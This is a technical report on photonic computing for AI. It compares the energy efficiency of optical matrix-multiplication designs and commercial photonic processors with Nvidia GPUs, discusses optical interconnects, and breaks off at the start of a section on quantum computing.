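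A ring responds to a series of evenly spaced wavelengths, so all the inputs have to fit into the gap between two of them, known as the free spectral range. Modulating a beam also spreads its light over a band about as wide as the sampling rate *f*. The ring's response must be about *M* = 10 times wider than that band, or it will distort the pulses. This gives

free spectral range ≥ *N* × *M* × *f*.

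With a typical range of 1 terahertz, *N* can be at most 100 at a billion samples per second and 10 at 10 billion. Since a core performs 2*N*²*f* operations per second, running it ten times faster would cut its maximum from 20 trillion operations per second to 2 trillion. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues suggest adding Bragg gratings, fine periodic patterns that reflect a narrow band of wavelengths, so that the rings' repeated responses no longer matter. The inputs could then spread over the 4-terahertz band commonly used in telecommunications, which would raise the limits on *N* to 400 and 40.

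A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines them. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits, so the device works as an adjustable splitter. A mesh of such splitters can represent any matrix, but the light has to pass through up to *N* + 1 of them in a row. If each transmits a fraction *a*, the share of one input's light that reaches one output is

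(1/*N*) × *a*^(*N*+1).

Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB), where each 10 dB is a factor of ten. At 0.23 dB per splitter, a 64 × 64 mesh loses 18 dB by sharing the light among its outputs and 15 dB in the splitters. After this total loss of 33 dB, one part in 2,000 of the light arrives. In a 128 × 128 mesh, one part in 120,000 would arrive. Small manufacturing errors also accumulate from splitter to splitter. Engineers can correct many of them by adjusting the finished chip, but this makes the chip less efficient.

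Crossbars avoid the long row of splitters. Each input runs along a row and gives 1/*N* of its light to each of the *N* columns, and an adjustable absorber at each junction applies the weight. Merging *N* beams into one waveguide with simple couplers then loses all but about 1/*N* of what remains, so the transmission is about 1/*N*². Doubling a crossbar's width therefore multiplies the total laser power by 5.7 but the number of operations by only 4. However, all the inputs can use the same wavelength, so the spectrum doesn't limit the crossbar's size. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues propose merging the beams with microrings, which would waste less light but bring back some of the spectral limit.

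Free-space machines send light through open space rather than along a flat chip. Lenses spread each input over many pixels of a programmable screen, each pixel dims its share of the light, and more lenses gather the results onto detectors. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) describes one such machine, which multiplied two lists of up to 505,521 numbers pair by pair and added up the results in one pass. Free-space machines can handle far more numbers at once than chips can, but they are bulky and need precise alignment.

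### The ceilings, compared with digital chips

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated how efficient the three on-chip designs could become. They assumed 8-bit inputs and outputs, and enough light to keep errors as low as in a digital system with 4-bit weights, which requires a signal about 50 times as strong as the noise. They treated waveguides and other passive parts as perfect, and assumed that the lasers turn 9% of their electricity into light on the chip. Their total includes converters, amplifiers, lasers and the power that holds the weights in place, but not memory, control or cooling.

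| Design | Largest core | Highest efficiency (TOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|
| Microring weight bank | 100 × 100 | 15 |
| Interferometer mesh | 800 × 800 | 10 |
| Crossbar | 100 × 100 | 0.4 |

Some of these upper limits are optimistic. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues say that microrings need a core wider than 100 to exceed 10 TOPS/W, yet they give 100 as the largest size. With their component values, the electronics alone would limit a 100-wide core to about 5 TOPS/W at a billion samples per second. An 800 × 800 mesh would lose more than 200 dB at 0.23 dB per splitter, so it would need splitters that lose roughly a tenth as much.

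A digital chip that matched these assumptions would multiply 8-bit inputs by 4-bit weights, so its efficiency should lie between Rubin's 9.7 TOPS/W at 8 bits and 19.4 TOPS/W at 4 bits. Those figures are for 1,800 watts and would fall to 7.6 and 15.2 at the 2,300 watts reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. The best optical designs would therefore be about as efficient as a GPU already in production, while silicon may improve 5- to 30-fold by 2036.

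The comparison is still biased towards light, because Rubin's power rating covers its main memory and the optical estimates don't. Nvidia's documentation gives a maximum design power of 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, including memory, CPUs and the links between GPUs. Dividing the rack's peak speed by that power gives 5.6 TOPS/W at 8 bits and 11 TOPS/W at 4 bits.

Later work with a more detailed treatment of noise is less encouraging. Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, modelled chips that use many wavelengths, many parallel paths and very fast pulses all at once. Their search found these best designs:

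| Effective precision | Best optical design (TOPS/W) | Rubin GPU (TOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 3.9 | no 2-bit mode |
| 4 bits | 1.4 | 19.4 |
| 8 bits | 0.025 | 9.7 |

Rubin is 14 times as efficient at 4 bits and almost 400 times as efficient at 8 bits. Effective bits measure the error in the result, while a digital chip's bits describe its inputs. Morison's conversion equates 4-bit digital arithmetic with 4.3 to 5.1 effective bits, so the true gap is somewhat wider.

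Zhu and colleagues got a much more favourable result when they simulated a crossbar with fast modulators for both inputs and weights. At 8 bits, it used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200, even counting lasers, converters and memory. They set the precision in the simulation, with higher precision requiring more energy for the converters and lasers. Morison and colleagues instead calculated the precision each design could achieve given noise from detectors, amplifiers and neighbouring wavelengths. They also studied a different circuit, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But Zhu and colleagues developed both the crossbar and the simulator. Nvidia's Rubin is also about twice as efficient as the B200 at 8 bits.

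### Holding the weights in place

Many optical weights need constant power. A typical heater in an interferometer mesh draws 25 milliwatts, so the 4,096 heaters of a 64 × 64 mesh would use about 100 watts just to hold the weights steady. At a billion samples per second, this power draw alone would limit the mesh to 0.08 TOPS/W.

Non-volatile weights would avoid this power use because they are made of phase-change materials, which switch between a glassy and a crystalline state and stay there without power. The highest microring figures depend on them. However, the non-volatile splitter that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues considered loses 0.3 dB instead of 0.23 dB. Over the 65 splitters in a 64 × 64 mesh, the difference adds up to 4.6 dB and almost triples the laser power. Phase-change materials also wear out with repeated rewriting, so they suit training poorly. Working devices exist,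 but Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues describe the low-loss versions as less mature than heaters.

### Why noise limits precision

An 8-bit result requires the detector to distinguish 256 levels of light. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages *n* photons fluctuates by about √*n*. Keeping those fluctuations below one part in 256 takes around 65,000 photons, which carry less than a hundredth of a picojoule at the wavelengths used in telecommunications. Those photons are shared across the whole sum, so a sum of 505,521 products needs only about an eighth of a photon per product.

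Real machines need far more light because their components add noise. The amplifier behind each detector has a fixed noise level that a stronger signal can overcome. But a stronger signal may need optical amplifiers, which add random light and can deliver only limited power. This power limit held back efficiency at every precision in Morison's designs. Other errors, including flicker in the laser and leakage between neighbouring wavelengths, grow with the signal, so extra light doesn't reduce them. A typical laser's flicker alone limits the result to 8 bits at 32 billion pulses per second.

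Higher precision also increases the energy needed for conversion. Each additional bit doubles the number of levels a converter has to distinguish and, by the standard formula, the energy per conversion, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies that energy by 16. Zhu and colleagues call this a precision wall. In their simulations, converters and modulators used more energy than lasers or memory traffic.

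McMahon considers more than 10 bits of precision difficult for any analog computer, and most optical designs achieve less. *MDTransformer* (2026), a design for running language models, offers less than 4 bits of effective precision. An experiment with 16 wavelengths achieved 4.3 bits at 20 billion pulses per second and 3.5 bits at 32 billion. Morison and colleagues analysed the same experiment with a stricter measure and got 2.5 and 1.7 bits.

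Careful calibration can make photonic chips more precise. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, measured an average error equivalent to 8.2 bits of precision over 1.28 million multiplications on a 16 × 16 chip. This is good evidence that a small core can reach 8 bits, but weaker evidence for large cores, which have to divide the light among more outputs.

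Neural networks can often run at 4 to 8 bits of precision, but training generally needs more. A processor can reach higher precision by splitting each number into pieces, but multiplying two numbers split in half takes four optical passes and four sets of conversions. *LightMat-HP* offers adjustable precision but needs substantial digital logic to manage it and reconstruct the results. Better components would help by a smaller factor. Morison and colleagues found that removing 6.5 dB of loss where chips connect and 1 dB at each amplifier would raise efficiency by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

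### Why optical chips hold so few weights

A waveguide can't be much narrower than the wavelength of its light, and bends and modulators take up even more room. McMahon gives a figure of up to a million optical components per square centimetre, compared with about 10 billion transistors. The gap in useful work is smaller, because a digital chip may be able to switch only around 3% of its transistors at once without overheating, and one optical component can handle several wavelengths.

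The gap matters more for storage. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann estimates that a microring weight takes up about 900 square micrometres. A model with 27 billion weights, like the one in Luo and colleagues' server measurements, would therefore need about 24 square metres of chip. Practical machines would have to keep most of the weights in electronic memory and load them into the optical core in batches.

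Each time the core receives new weights, converters have to turn them into voltages. At the converter efficiency assumed above, this takes 3.8 picojoules per 8-bit weight, while Rubin uses 0.2 picojoules for an entire 8-bit multiplication and addition. The optical chip has to use each weight about 19 times before the conversion energy per operation falls to Rubin's level, without counting the energy for inputs and outputs. Long prompts and large batches of users allow that much reuse, but generating text for a single user does not.

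*Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) identifies the digital-to-analog converters as the part that uses the most power, and proposes sharing them across very large matrices. Another remedy, still a research proposal, is the analog memory scheme that Zhu and colleagues describe. A small capacitor beside each microring holds the ring's voltage, so one converter can set many rings in turn. An *N* × *N* core then needs only *N* converters for its weights instead of *N*². They still have to make *N*² conversions for every complete change of weights, so the scheme saves hardware and idle power but does little for weights that the chip uses only once.

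Attention to earlier tokens is also difficult because both sets of numbers being multiplied are new, so the chip can't prepare the weights in advance. To program an interferometer mesh, a computer must first break the matrix down into settings for the individual splitters. Zhu and colleagues report that this takes an ordinary processor about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix, long enough for an optical core to process more than a million inputs. Because this makes meshes suitable only for fixed weights, newer designs use fast modulators to encode both sets of numbers. The modulators allow attention but require more conversions.

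### Why the light has to stop after every layer

Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies nonlinear steps, whose output is not proportional to their input. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. Without such steps, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Transistors handle these nonlinear steps easily. Light beams normally pass through each other unchanged, so it is easy to route many signals through a small space but hard to make one signal control another.

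Foradori, Auslender and colleagues note in *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) that common optical materials have only a weak nonlinear response. Designers usually convert the light back into an electrical signal or trap it in a resonator to strengthen that response. When Ren and colleagues ran a small language model, their optical chip handled the matrix multiplications, and electronics did the softmax and the other nonlinear steps. The system therefore had to convert each layer's results from light to electrical signals and back.

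Optical memory would not easily solve this problem. Delay lines can hold a signal briefly, but storing it for one microsecond would take more than 100 metres of waveguide. Even at the low losses McMahon quotes, almost no light would reach the far end. Foradori and colleagues describe other ways to store information, including resonators and phase-change materials. Phase-change devices can hold weights for a long time but are too slow to store results that change with every pulse.

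Researchers have made progress on optical nonlinearity despite the obstacles. McMahon cites a device that switches with only a few photons, using attojoules of energy, and Ren and colleagues used calibrated optical responses for a simple nonlinear step while training a small two-layer network. But a deep network needs many such steps in a row. The light grows weaker at each one, and some nonlinear materials change its wavelength, so the next stage may not be able to use it. Amplifiers can restore the brightness, but they use more energy and add noise. Nobody has yet shown a cheap, easily manufactured device that would keep a large language model's data in optical form from layer to layer.

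### Larger matrices in free space

If every layer needs conversion, the best remedy is to do more work between conversions. McMahon thinks the most likely near-term route to a large advantage is a free-space machine that multiplies a matrix by a vector of about 10,000 numbers every nanosecond. By the electronics-only estimate above, it could reach 530 TOPS/W, about 55 times Rubin's efficiency at 8 bits. But McMahon also accounts for moving data, and expects that an optical processor will probably have to handle vectors of more than 10,000 numbers just to overtake electronics. He made that prediction when Nvidia's H100 was the standard of comparison, and Rubin is 3.4 times as efficient at 8 bits.

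Such a machine would need 100 million pixels, about ten times as many as commercial light modulators have. A wider core also spreads the light more thinly, and faster pulses each contain fewer photons, so the machine may need stronger lasers to stay precise. McMahon's group has performed more than 500,000 multiplications in one pass of light, but slow input and output stages left the prototype many orders of magnitude behind an electronic processor.

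In *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode*, Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues (2026) simulated a smaller version that would suit some AI work. The team comes from the National University of Singapore and Lumai, a British company that develops free-space processors. In their design, each input beam spreads along one row of a chip covered with tiny movable mirrors, whose positions represent the weights. A lens adds up the light in each column. One unit holds 2,048 × 2,048 weights and, with eight wavelengths, would perform 537 quadrillion operations per second at peak, about 30 times Rubin's 8-bit speed.

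The mirrors are slow to change, so the weights have to stay in place while many inputs pass through. Bagchi and colleagues found that this suits part of a language model's attention step. For each earlier token, a model normally stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values. The proposed machine stores one list, and the optical units recalculate both from it. That halves the data it must fetch from memory, although in a large model one layer's fixed weights would fill 72 optical units. On simulated models with 32,000-token contexts, attention ran 1.92 to 1.99 times as fast as on an ideal GPU with the same memory speed. Faster optics could not raise the speedup above two, because the machine would still have to fetch the other half of the data.

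## What have photonic processors and optical links achieved?

Photonic processors can now run real neural networks, but only small ones. The two best-documented machines do fewer operations per joule than Nvidia's current GPUs. Researchers report efficiencies hundreds of times higher for a few experimental systems, largely because they count operations and energy differently. Optical links, which carry data between chips without calculating anything, are already sold commercially.

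### PACE, a chip for optimisation problems

In April 2025 two companies published papers on photonic processors in *Nature*. One, Lightelligence, built PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine) to solve optimisation problems. A typical one is max-cut, which involves dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them.

PACE searches for a solution by repeatedly updating a trial answer (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). It represents the answer as 64 beams of light, each on or off, and sends them through a 64 × 64 array of adjustable weights. Electronic circuits compare the total light at each output with a threshold to produce 64 new ones and zeros. These become the next trial answer, and the process repeats until the answer stops changing.

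Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), who all work for Lightelligence, report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that each PACE cycle takes 3 nanoseconds and that results are accurate to 7.61 bits on average. Noise is a nuisance in most analog computers, but PACE adjusts its lasers and amplifiers to add random errors, which can move the search away from a poor solution.

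According to Liu and colleagues, PACE solves these problems about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. Dumé gives a factor of 500 and a solution time of five nanoseconds, but five nanoseconds is long enough for only one or two cycles, so most problems must take longer. Both comparisons favor PACE, because a GPU takes a few microseconds just to start a calculation and a problem with 64 variables leaves most of the GPU idle.

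Foradori and colleagues put PACE's efficiency at 4.21 TOPS/W without its lasers and 2.38 TOPS/W with them. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) gives its speed as 8.19 trillion operations per second. These figures imply that PACE draws about 3.4 watts, including 1.5 for the lasers. It's unclear whether that total covers all the electricity a complete machine would need. The speed assumes a new set of inputs every nanosecond. If each cycle has to wait 3 nanoseconds for the one before, as in an optimisation problem, the speed falls to about 2.7 trillion operations per second. A rack of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs achieves 5.6 TOPS/W at 8 bits, including memory.

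### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter, the other company, designed its processor for neural networks. It combines six chips in one package and has four 128 × 128 optical cores. Light carries the inputs, but Zhu and colleagues report that electronics beside the photodetectors set the weights. The processor can therefore change its weights without waiting for optical parts to retune.

In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter's founder, Nicholas Harris, describes two methods for getting accurate results from imprecise analog hardware. The first is a number format called adaptive block floating point. Before a calculation, the processor divides a block of numbers by the largest of them, so that even a block of very small numbers fills the converters' range. It multiplies the result by the same factor afterwards. The second is to amplify the analog result before a converter reads it. The converter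 can then detect small differences that would otherwise fall between two of its steps, although the largest values may exceed its range.

With these methods, the processor ran several networks without retraining them, including ResNet, which classifies images; BERT, which analyses text; and a network that plays Atari games. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also lists NanoGPT, a small text generator that the company tested on Shakespeare, and a network that picks out pets in photographs. According to Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 reached 97.8% of its accuracy on a 32-bit digital computer when tested on a standard set of small images. If the digital version got 95% of the images right, the photonic one would get about 93%, and its error rate would be about 40% higher.

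These are also small models by current standards. The most common version of BERT has about 110 million weights, while the model in Luo and colleagues' server measurements had 27 billion. Even so, Lightmatter works at a far larger scale than the universities. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) presents a rack-mounted machine with nine inputs and three outputs, which uses 27 weights at a time.

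Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 TOPS/W. Producing that light would take 18 watts of electricity at the 9% laser efficiency that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assumed. Unless the 78 watts already include the lasers, the efficiency is nearer 0.7 TOPS/W. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, is rated at 0.78 TOPS/W for 16-bit arithmetic, and its Rubin GPU at 2.2.

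Electronics probably set the processor's pace. Lightmatter says its optical core takes 200 picoseconds to multiply a vector by a matrix, but 65.5 trillion operations per second works out at only one multiplication per core every 2 nanoseconds. The package also contains 50 billion transistors, more than half as many as an H100. Many of them control the optical parts, because light-handling components drift with temperature and each one needs its own circuit to keep it stable. (Lightmatter gives the number of photonic components as one million in one place and over 200,000 in another.)

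### LightGen and a free-space machine

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports far higher efficiency for LightGen, a photonic chip that generates images. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, describes the design. LightGen has over two million photonic neurons, the points at which it adjusts passing light. An image generator turns a short description into a large picture, so the number of values must grow along the way. Earlier photonic chips used slow conversions for this, while LightGen does it in light. The team used it to generate images, remove noise from them, change their style and produce three-dimensional scenes.

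Lightelligence's *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026) puts LightGen's speed at 35,700 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and its efficiency at 664 TOPS/W, both "under conservative estimates", and compares the chip with the A100. The efficiency figure would make LightGen about 850 times as efficient as the A100 at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues say they measured a more than hundredfold advantage over electronic chips end to end. LightGen's speed depends on the spatial light modulator, the programmable screen that feeds images into the chip.

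Hadia and colleagues give an unusually clear breakdown of the power used by S²NN, a free-space machine that recognises handwritten digits with four layers of optical processing. A mirror array and a light modulator draw 11.2 watts each, two light sources draw 10.3 watts together, and the image sensor draws 0.5 watts, for a total of 33.2 watts. The machine performs 418 trillion operations per second, which gives 12.6 TOPS/W. Because the total is a sum of the separate parts, it may leave out some of the power the whole apparatus draws.

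| | PACE | Lightmatter's processor | LightGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Optimisation problems | Small image, text and game-playing networks | Generating and editing images |
| Optical hardware | One 64 × 64 core | Four 128 × 128 cores | Over 2 million photonic neurons |
| Precision | On-off inputs, 7.61 bits on average | 16-bit block format | Analog |
| Trillion operations per second | 8.19 | 65.5 | 35,700 |
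| TOPS/W | 4.21 without lasers, 2.38 with them | About 0.8 | 664 |
| Left out or uncertain | Possibly some of the complete machine | Host processors, and perhaps the lasers' losses | Rests on estimates, with no standard count of operations |

### Why the figures are hundreds of times apart

Published efficiency figures vary partly because some leave out part of the energy used. Leaving out the lasers makes PACE look 1.8 times as efficient. Ren and colleagues calculate 47.6 TOPS/W for their lithium niobate chip, which implies that it draws about a watt, but they state that this is not the efficiency of a complete system. Zhu and colleagues attribute the wide range of published figures to differences in which components researchers include, such as lasers, converters and control circuits, and in workload, precision and how busy they assume the hardware to be.

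However, the most extreme efficiency figure in Hadia and colleagues' review accounts for most of the system's energy use. ACCEL, a chip that sorts images into three classes, reportedly achieves 74,800 TOPS/W, about 31,000 times PACE's efficiency, counting the energy used by the light source, memory, control and analog electronics. The figure is so high because of how ACCEL's designers count operations, attributing more than 99% of them to the optics.

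If light from every pixel on a 1,000-by-1,000 screen spreads to every point on a detector of the same size, it follows a trillion paths. Counting a multiplication and an addition for each path gives two trillion operations per flash of light. But the light would spread the same way whatever the network had learned, and a digital computer can calculate the spreading in around 200 million operations with a shortcut, the fast Fourier transform. The optical machine's count is therefore ten thousand times the number of operations a digital computer would need. Light waves also have a size and a phase, so each path multiplies two-part numbers. Counting those multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, as the S²NN figures do, raises the total about another fourfold.

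An optical machine of this kind may still save a lot of energy on the task it was built for, but its TOPS/W figure doesn't show how much it would save on a language model, whose billions of learned weights have no such shortcut.

LightGen's lead also depends on which GPU it is compared with. Rubin at 4 bits performs 25 times as many operations per joule as the A100 at 16 bits. If an image generator can tolerate the lower precision, LightGen's 850-fold lead shrinks to 34-fold, before any correction for how its operations are counted. The GPU figures also overstate efficiency, because they are peak ratings that exclude the energy used by the rest of the server.

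### What the companies offer in late 2026

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, Germany, has placed photonic processors in working computer centres. In March 2026 it installed its second generation at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, which serves universities across Bavaria. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) lists 50 times faster matrix multiplication, 25 times faster image recognition with ResNet-18, and six times less energy for typical work. These comparisons are all with Q.ANT's first generation, so they don't show whether the new processors are better than a GPU. Q.ANT also says photonic computing could cut power per task by up to 90 times, but gives no measurements. The centre's chairman calls the technology promising and says its evaluation is under way.

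In August, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) started a Q.ANT test system with about €4.3 million of government funding. KIT reports in *Turbo Computing with Light Saves Time and Energy* (2026) that researchers are now looking for the applications that best suit the processors. In November, Q.ANT's chips entered a pilot at a cloud provider, according to Darth Sahara's *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026) on the Russian news site iXBT.

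Q.ANT has also moved to more demanding AI models. In June 2026 it ran a recurrent network and a diffusion model, the kind of model used to generate images, according to a company announcement in Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. In November it introduced an improved processor that performs Fourier transforms and, together with an AMD GPU, ran a large language model. Peddie (2026) says in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* that commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027.

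Fourier transforms suit optics because each one multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so the chip never has to load new weights. But standard language models don't use them, and in the demonstration the GPU may have done all the multiplication by learned weights. To judge the result, an operator would need to know how much of the work Q.ANT's chip did, and how much electricity the chip and GPU together used compared with the GPU alone.

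Lumai, the British company whose free-space design Bagchi and colleagues simulated, claims energy savings of up to 90%, but its news page gives no measurements to support this (Lumai, 2026). A 90% saving would be a tenfold gain over today's GPUs, which would shrink to at most twofold by 2036 if silicon improves as expected. Live in the Future, a blog, lists Lumai's Iris Nova server as running Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, but at an undisclosed speed. It estimates the server's efficiency at 29 to 57 TOPS/W, exactly ten times the range it gives for Nvidia's H100, so the estimate only restates Lumai's claim.

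The research closest to a large-language-model result uses much smaller models. *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, 2026) reports 330 TOPS/W for a processor tested with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. No photonic company appears to have published how much electricity a complete machine uses per token when running a large language model at a stated speed and accuracy, which is the result a data-centre operator would want most.

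US export controls give China a further reason to invest in photonics, because they restrict its access to the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In June 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened a laboratory for photonic computing chips, which will study chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, reports that the laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, sees advantages for photonic computing in bandwidth, delay and energy, but says researchers must first overcome fundamental scientific problems.

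Photonic chips can be made in older factories. PACE's control chip uses a 28-nanometre process, several generations behind the processes used for Nvidia's GPUs. A photonic processor no better than Rubin could therefore be useful to a buyer who can't get Rubin. It would not meet the tenfold standard, but selling it could give its maker money and experience for later designs.

### Where light already helps: moving data

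A copper wire weakens a signal more when the wire is longer or the signal changes faster. At the speeds AI chips now use, copper cables work well over only a metre or two, so data centres already connect distant racks with optical fibre. A transmitter turns the bits into pulses of light, and a detector at the far end turns the pulses back into electrical signals.

The energy used for conversion is a major drawback of optical arithmetic, but much less of a problem for optical links. An optical link usually sends one or two bits per pulse, so its detector only has to distinguish two or four levels of light, instead of the 256 in an 8-bit result, and can tolerate modest noise. A long copper link also needs powerful circuits at each end, which the optical link's conversion circuits replace.

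Until recently, most optical links used pluggable modules at the edge of a circuit board. Data had to travel many centimetres over copper to reach the module, which needed extra electronics to clean up the signal. Engineers now put the optical parts in the same package as the chip, a few millimetres away. Nvidia announced network switches of this kind in 2025 and said they would cut the power for a link carrying 1.6 trillion bits per second from 30 watts to 9.

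| Type of link | Energy per bit |
|---|---|
| Short copper link between A100 GPUs | 8 pJ |
| Pluggable optical module | 19 pJ |
| Optics inside the package | 5.6 pJ |

The copper value comes from Karfakis and colleagues' model of an older GPU, and newer copper links may do better. Over short distances, copper has used less energy than pluggable optics, and roughly as much as optics in the package. In-package optics offer a much clearer energy saving over longer distances, where the alternative is a pluggable module.

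An optical circuit switch removes even more conversions. An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads where each packet of data should go, and turns the data back into light. In an optical circuit switch, tiny mirrors steer the beam from one fibre into another. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, so these switches suit connections that stay the same for a while, such as those between groups of chips training one model. Google has connected its TPU chips this way for several generations, including the Ironwood systems of 2025, which link up to 9,216 chips. Its engineers reported in 2023 that the switches and their optical parts used under 3% of the total power in an earlier system.

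Links inside the package are at an earlier stage. Patel and Singh call Lightmatter's Passage an "early product". It can carry 114 trillion bits per second in total. Moving that much data at 8 picojoules per bit would take 912 watts, almost as much as a B200 GPU, so small savings per bit add up. Nvidia announced switches with built-in optics for 2025 and 2026 but doesn't plan optical links between GPUs until 2028.

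The direct energy saving for a whole data centre is modest. By Epoch AI's ratios, networking and other equipment outside the servers uses about 12% of the electricity that goes to computing equipment. If pluggable modules used all of that 12% and Nvidia's 70% saving applied to every module, the data centre would do about 9% more work per joule. The real gain would be smaller, because the 12% also includes switching chips and other machines.

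Faster optical links could benefit operators most by keeping expensive chips busy, since hardware is their main cost. In large training runs, chips fall well short of their peak speed, partly because they wait for data from one another. If better links raised their speed from 40% to 50% of the peak, the same chips would do 25% more work. Busier chips also draw more power, so the links would mostly save money rather than energy.

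Lightmatter itself has chosen the market for connecting chips. In the article that presents its photonic processor, the company states that "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips" and that it is fully committed to solving it. Lightmatter had a working processor and knew its costs better than any outsider, so this choice suggests that it saw little demand for the processor in its present form. Harris gives a reason that follows from Amdahl's law: even if calculating used almost no energy, moving the data would still limit the whole machine.

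The decision is weaker evidence about 2036, because a young company has to sell what customers need now, and every maker of AI chips needs better links, whatever kind of arithmetic its chips do. Harris still argues that optical processors could become viable, particularly as AI moves to 4-bit numbers. A large market for links would also make parts for optical arithmetic cheaper, because both use lasers, modulators, detectors and similar packaging. But it would not solve the problems specific to arithmetic, such as analog precision and the space needed for weights.

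### Other practical uses

Optical processing has an advantage when data already arrives as light, because the data doesn't first have to be converted from an electrical signal. Light pulses spread out and overlap as they travel down a long fibre, and a telecommunications receiver has to correct this distortion. Foradori and colleagues review photonic networks that could do so before the signal is converted to an electrical one. They also note that an optical processor can use properties such as phase and polarisation, whereas an ordinary detector records only brightness.

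Cameras and microscopes offer a similar opportunity for optical processing. Hadia and colleagues describe metasurfaces, thin sheets patterned with structures smaller than a wavelength, which detect the edges in a scene before the light reaches the sensor. The sheet uses no power and processes the whole image at once, leaving less work for the digital processor. Each sheet performs one fixed operation, which is a serious drawback in a data centre but not in an instrument that always does the same job.

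The same mathematics also lets devices compute with radio waves instead of light. Hadia and colleagues review programmable surfaces that classify microwaves directly, and a small network with 16 inputs that does so in a circuit. One radio-frequency machine multiplies by a 5 × 5 matrix in about 110 nanoseconds and can solve sets of equations by feeding its output back into its input. A photonic chip can process radio signals too if they modulate a laser beam, which avoids digitising a very wide band of frequencies first. Liu and colleagues list wide-band microwave processing among the tasks that need more speed than electronics can easily provide.

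Very short delays are the clearest strength of photonic processors. Hadia and colleagues cite a chip that classified images in 0.57 nanoseconds, and ACCEL processes a frame in 72 nanoseconds. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a chip that performs all the main steps of a small neural network in light, including the nonlinear ones, and suggests using it in high-speed telecommunications and in lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Photonic machines such as PACE could also be used for optimisation. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, published in *Nature* by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, presents a Microsoft machine for both optimisation and AI inference.

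Few AI tasks need answers this quickly. Liu and colleagues suggest self-driving cars, but a car at motorway speed moves only 30 nanometres in a nanosecond, and its cameras take milliseconds to capture a frame. Such speed is more useful when the signal itself changes within nanoseconds, as in fibre-optic receivers and radar. The processor also has to be right beside the detector or antenna, because sending data to an accelerator card and back in an ordinary server takes around a microsecond, over a thousand times as long as the fastest of these chips needs for the calculation.

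## Could a quantum computer train or run AI models faster?

Photonic chips are designed to do the same multiplications as a GPU more efficiently, whereas a quantum computer could only be faster by using fewer operations, because each of its operations takes far longer than a transistor's. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, predicts that quantum operations will remain slower. For a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, a quantum computer needs enormously fewer operations. An advantage is harder to achieve in AI, which involves huge amounts of ordinary data and already runs well on GPUs.

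### Why it isn't a faster general-purpose machine

Thirty ordinary bits hold one of about a billion possible strings of ones and zeros, while thirty qubits can be in a superposition of all of them, with a number called an amplitude attached to each string. Measuring the qubits gives only one string and destroys the rest of the superposition. The probability of getting a particular string is the square of its amplitude's size.

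A quantum computer can apply a function to all billion strings at once, but it isn't equivalent to a billion computers working in parallel, because a measurement returns the result for only one random string. A laptop could get the same result by picking a string at random and applying the function to it.

To do better, a quantum algorithm needs interference. Amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so they can cancel. One common gate turns a qubit from 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, with amplitudes of about 0.71 each. Applying the gate again creates two routes to each outcome. The routes to 1 have amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The routes to 0 have amplitudes of +0.5 each, which add up to 1, so the qubit is certain to be 0. A useful algorithm makes the wrong answers cancel like this before the measurement, but researchers know how to do that for only some problems.

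Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm works on almost any problem where a computer can test whether an answer is right. With *N* possible answers, each starts with an amplitude of 1/√*N*. Every step adds about 2/√*N* to the amplitude of the right answer, so it takes about 0.79 × √*N* steps to make that answer nearly certain. For a million possible answers, the algorithm takes about 785 steps, while an ordinary computer would need 500,000 tests on average. This is a quadratic speedup, because the number of steps is roughly the square root of the number an ordinary computer would need.

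Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm gives an exponential speedup over the best known classical (non-quantum) methods. A number can be factored by finding how often a certain pattern repeats, which interference can reveal. The work then grows only as a modest power of the number's length, instead of multiplying as the number gets longer.

### When does a quadratic speedup pay off?

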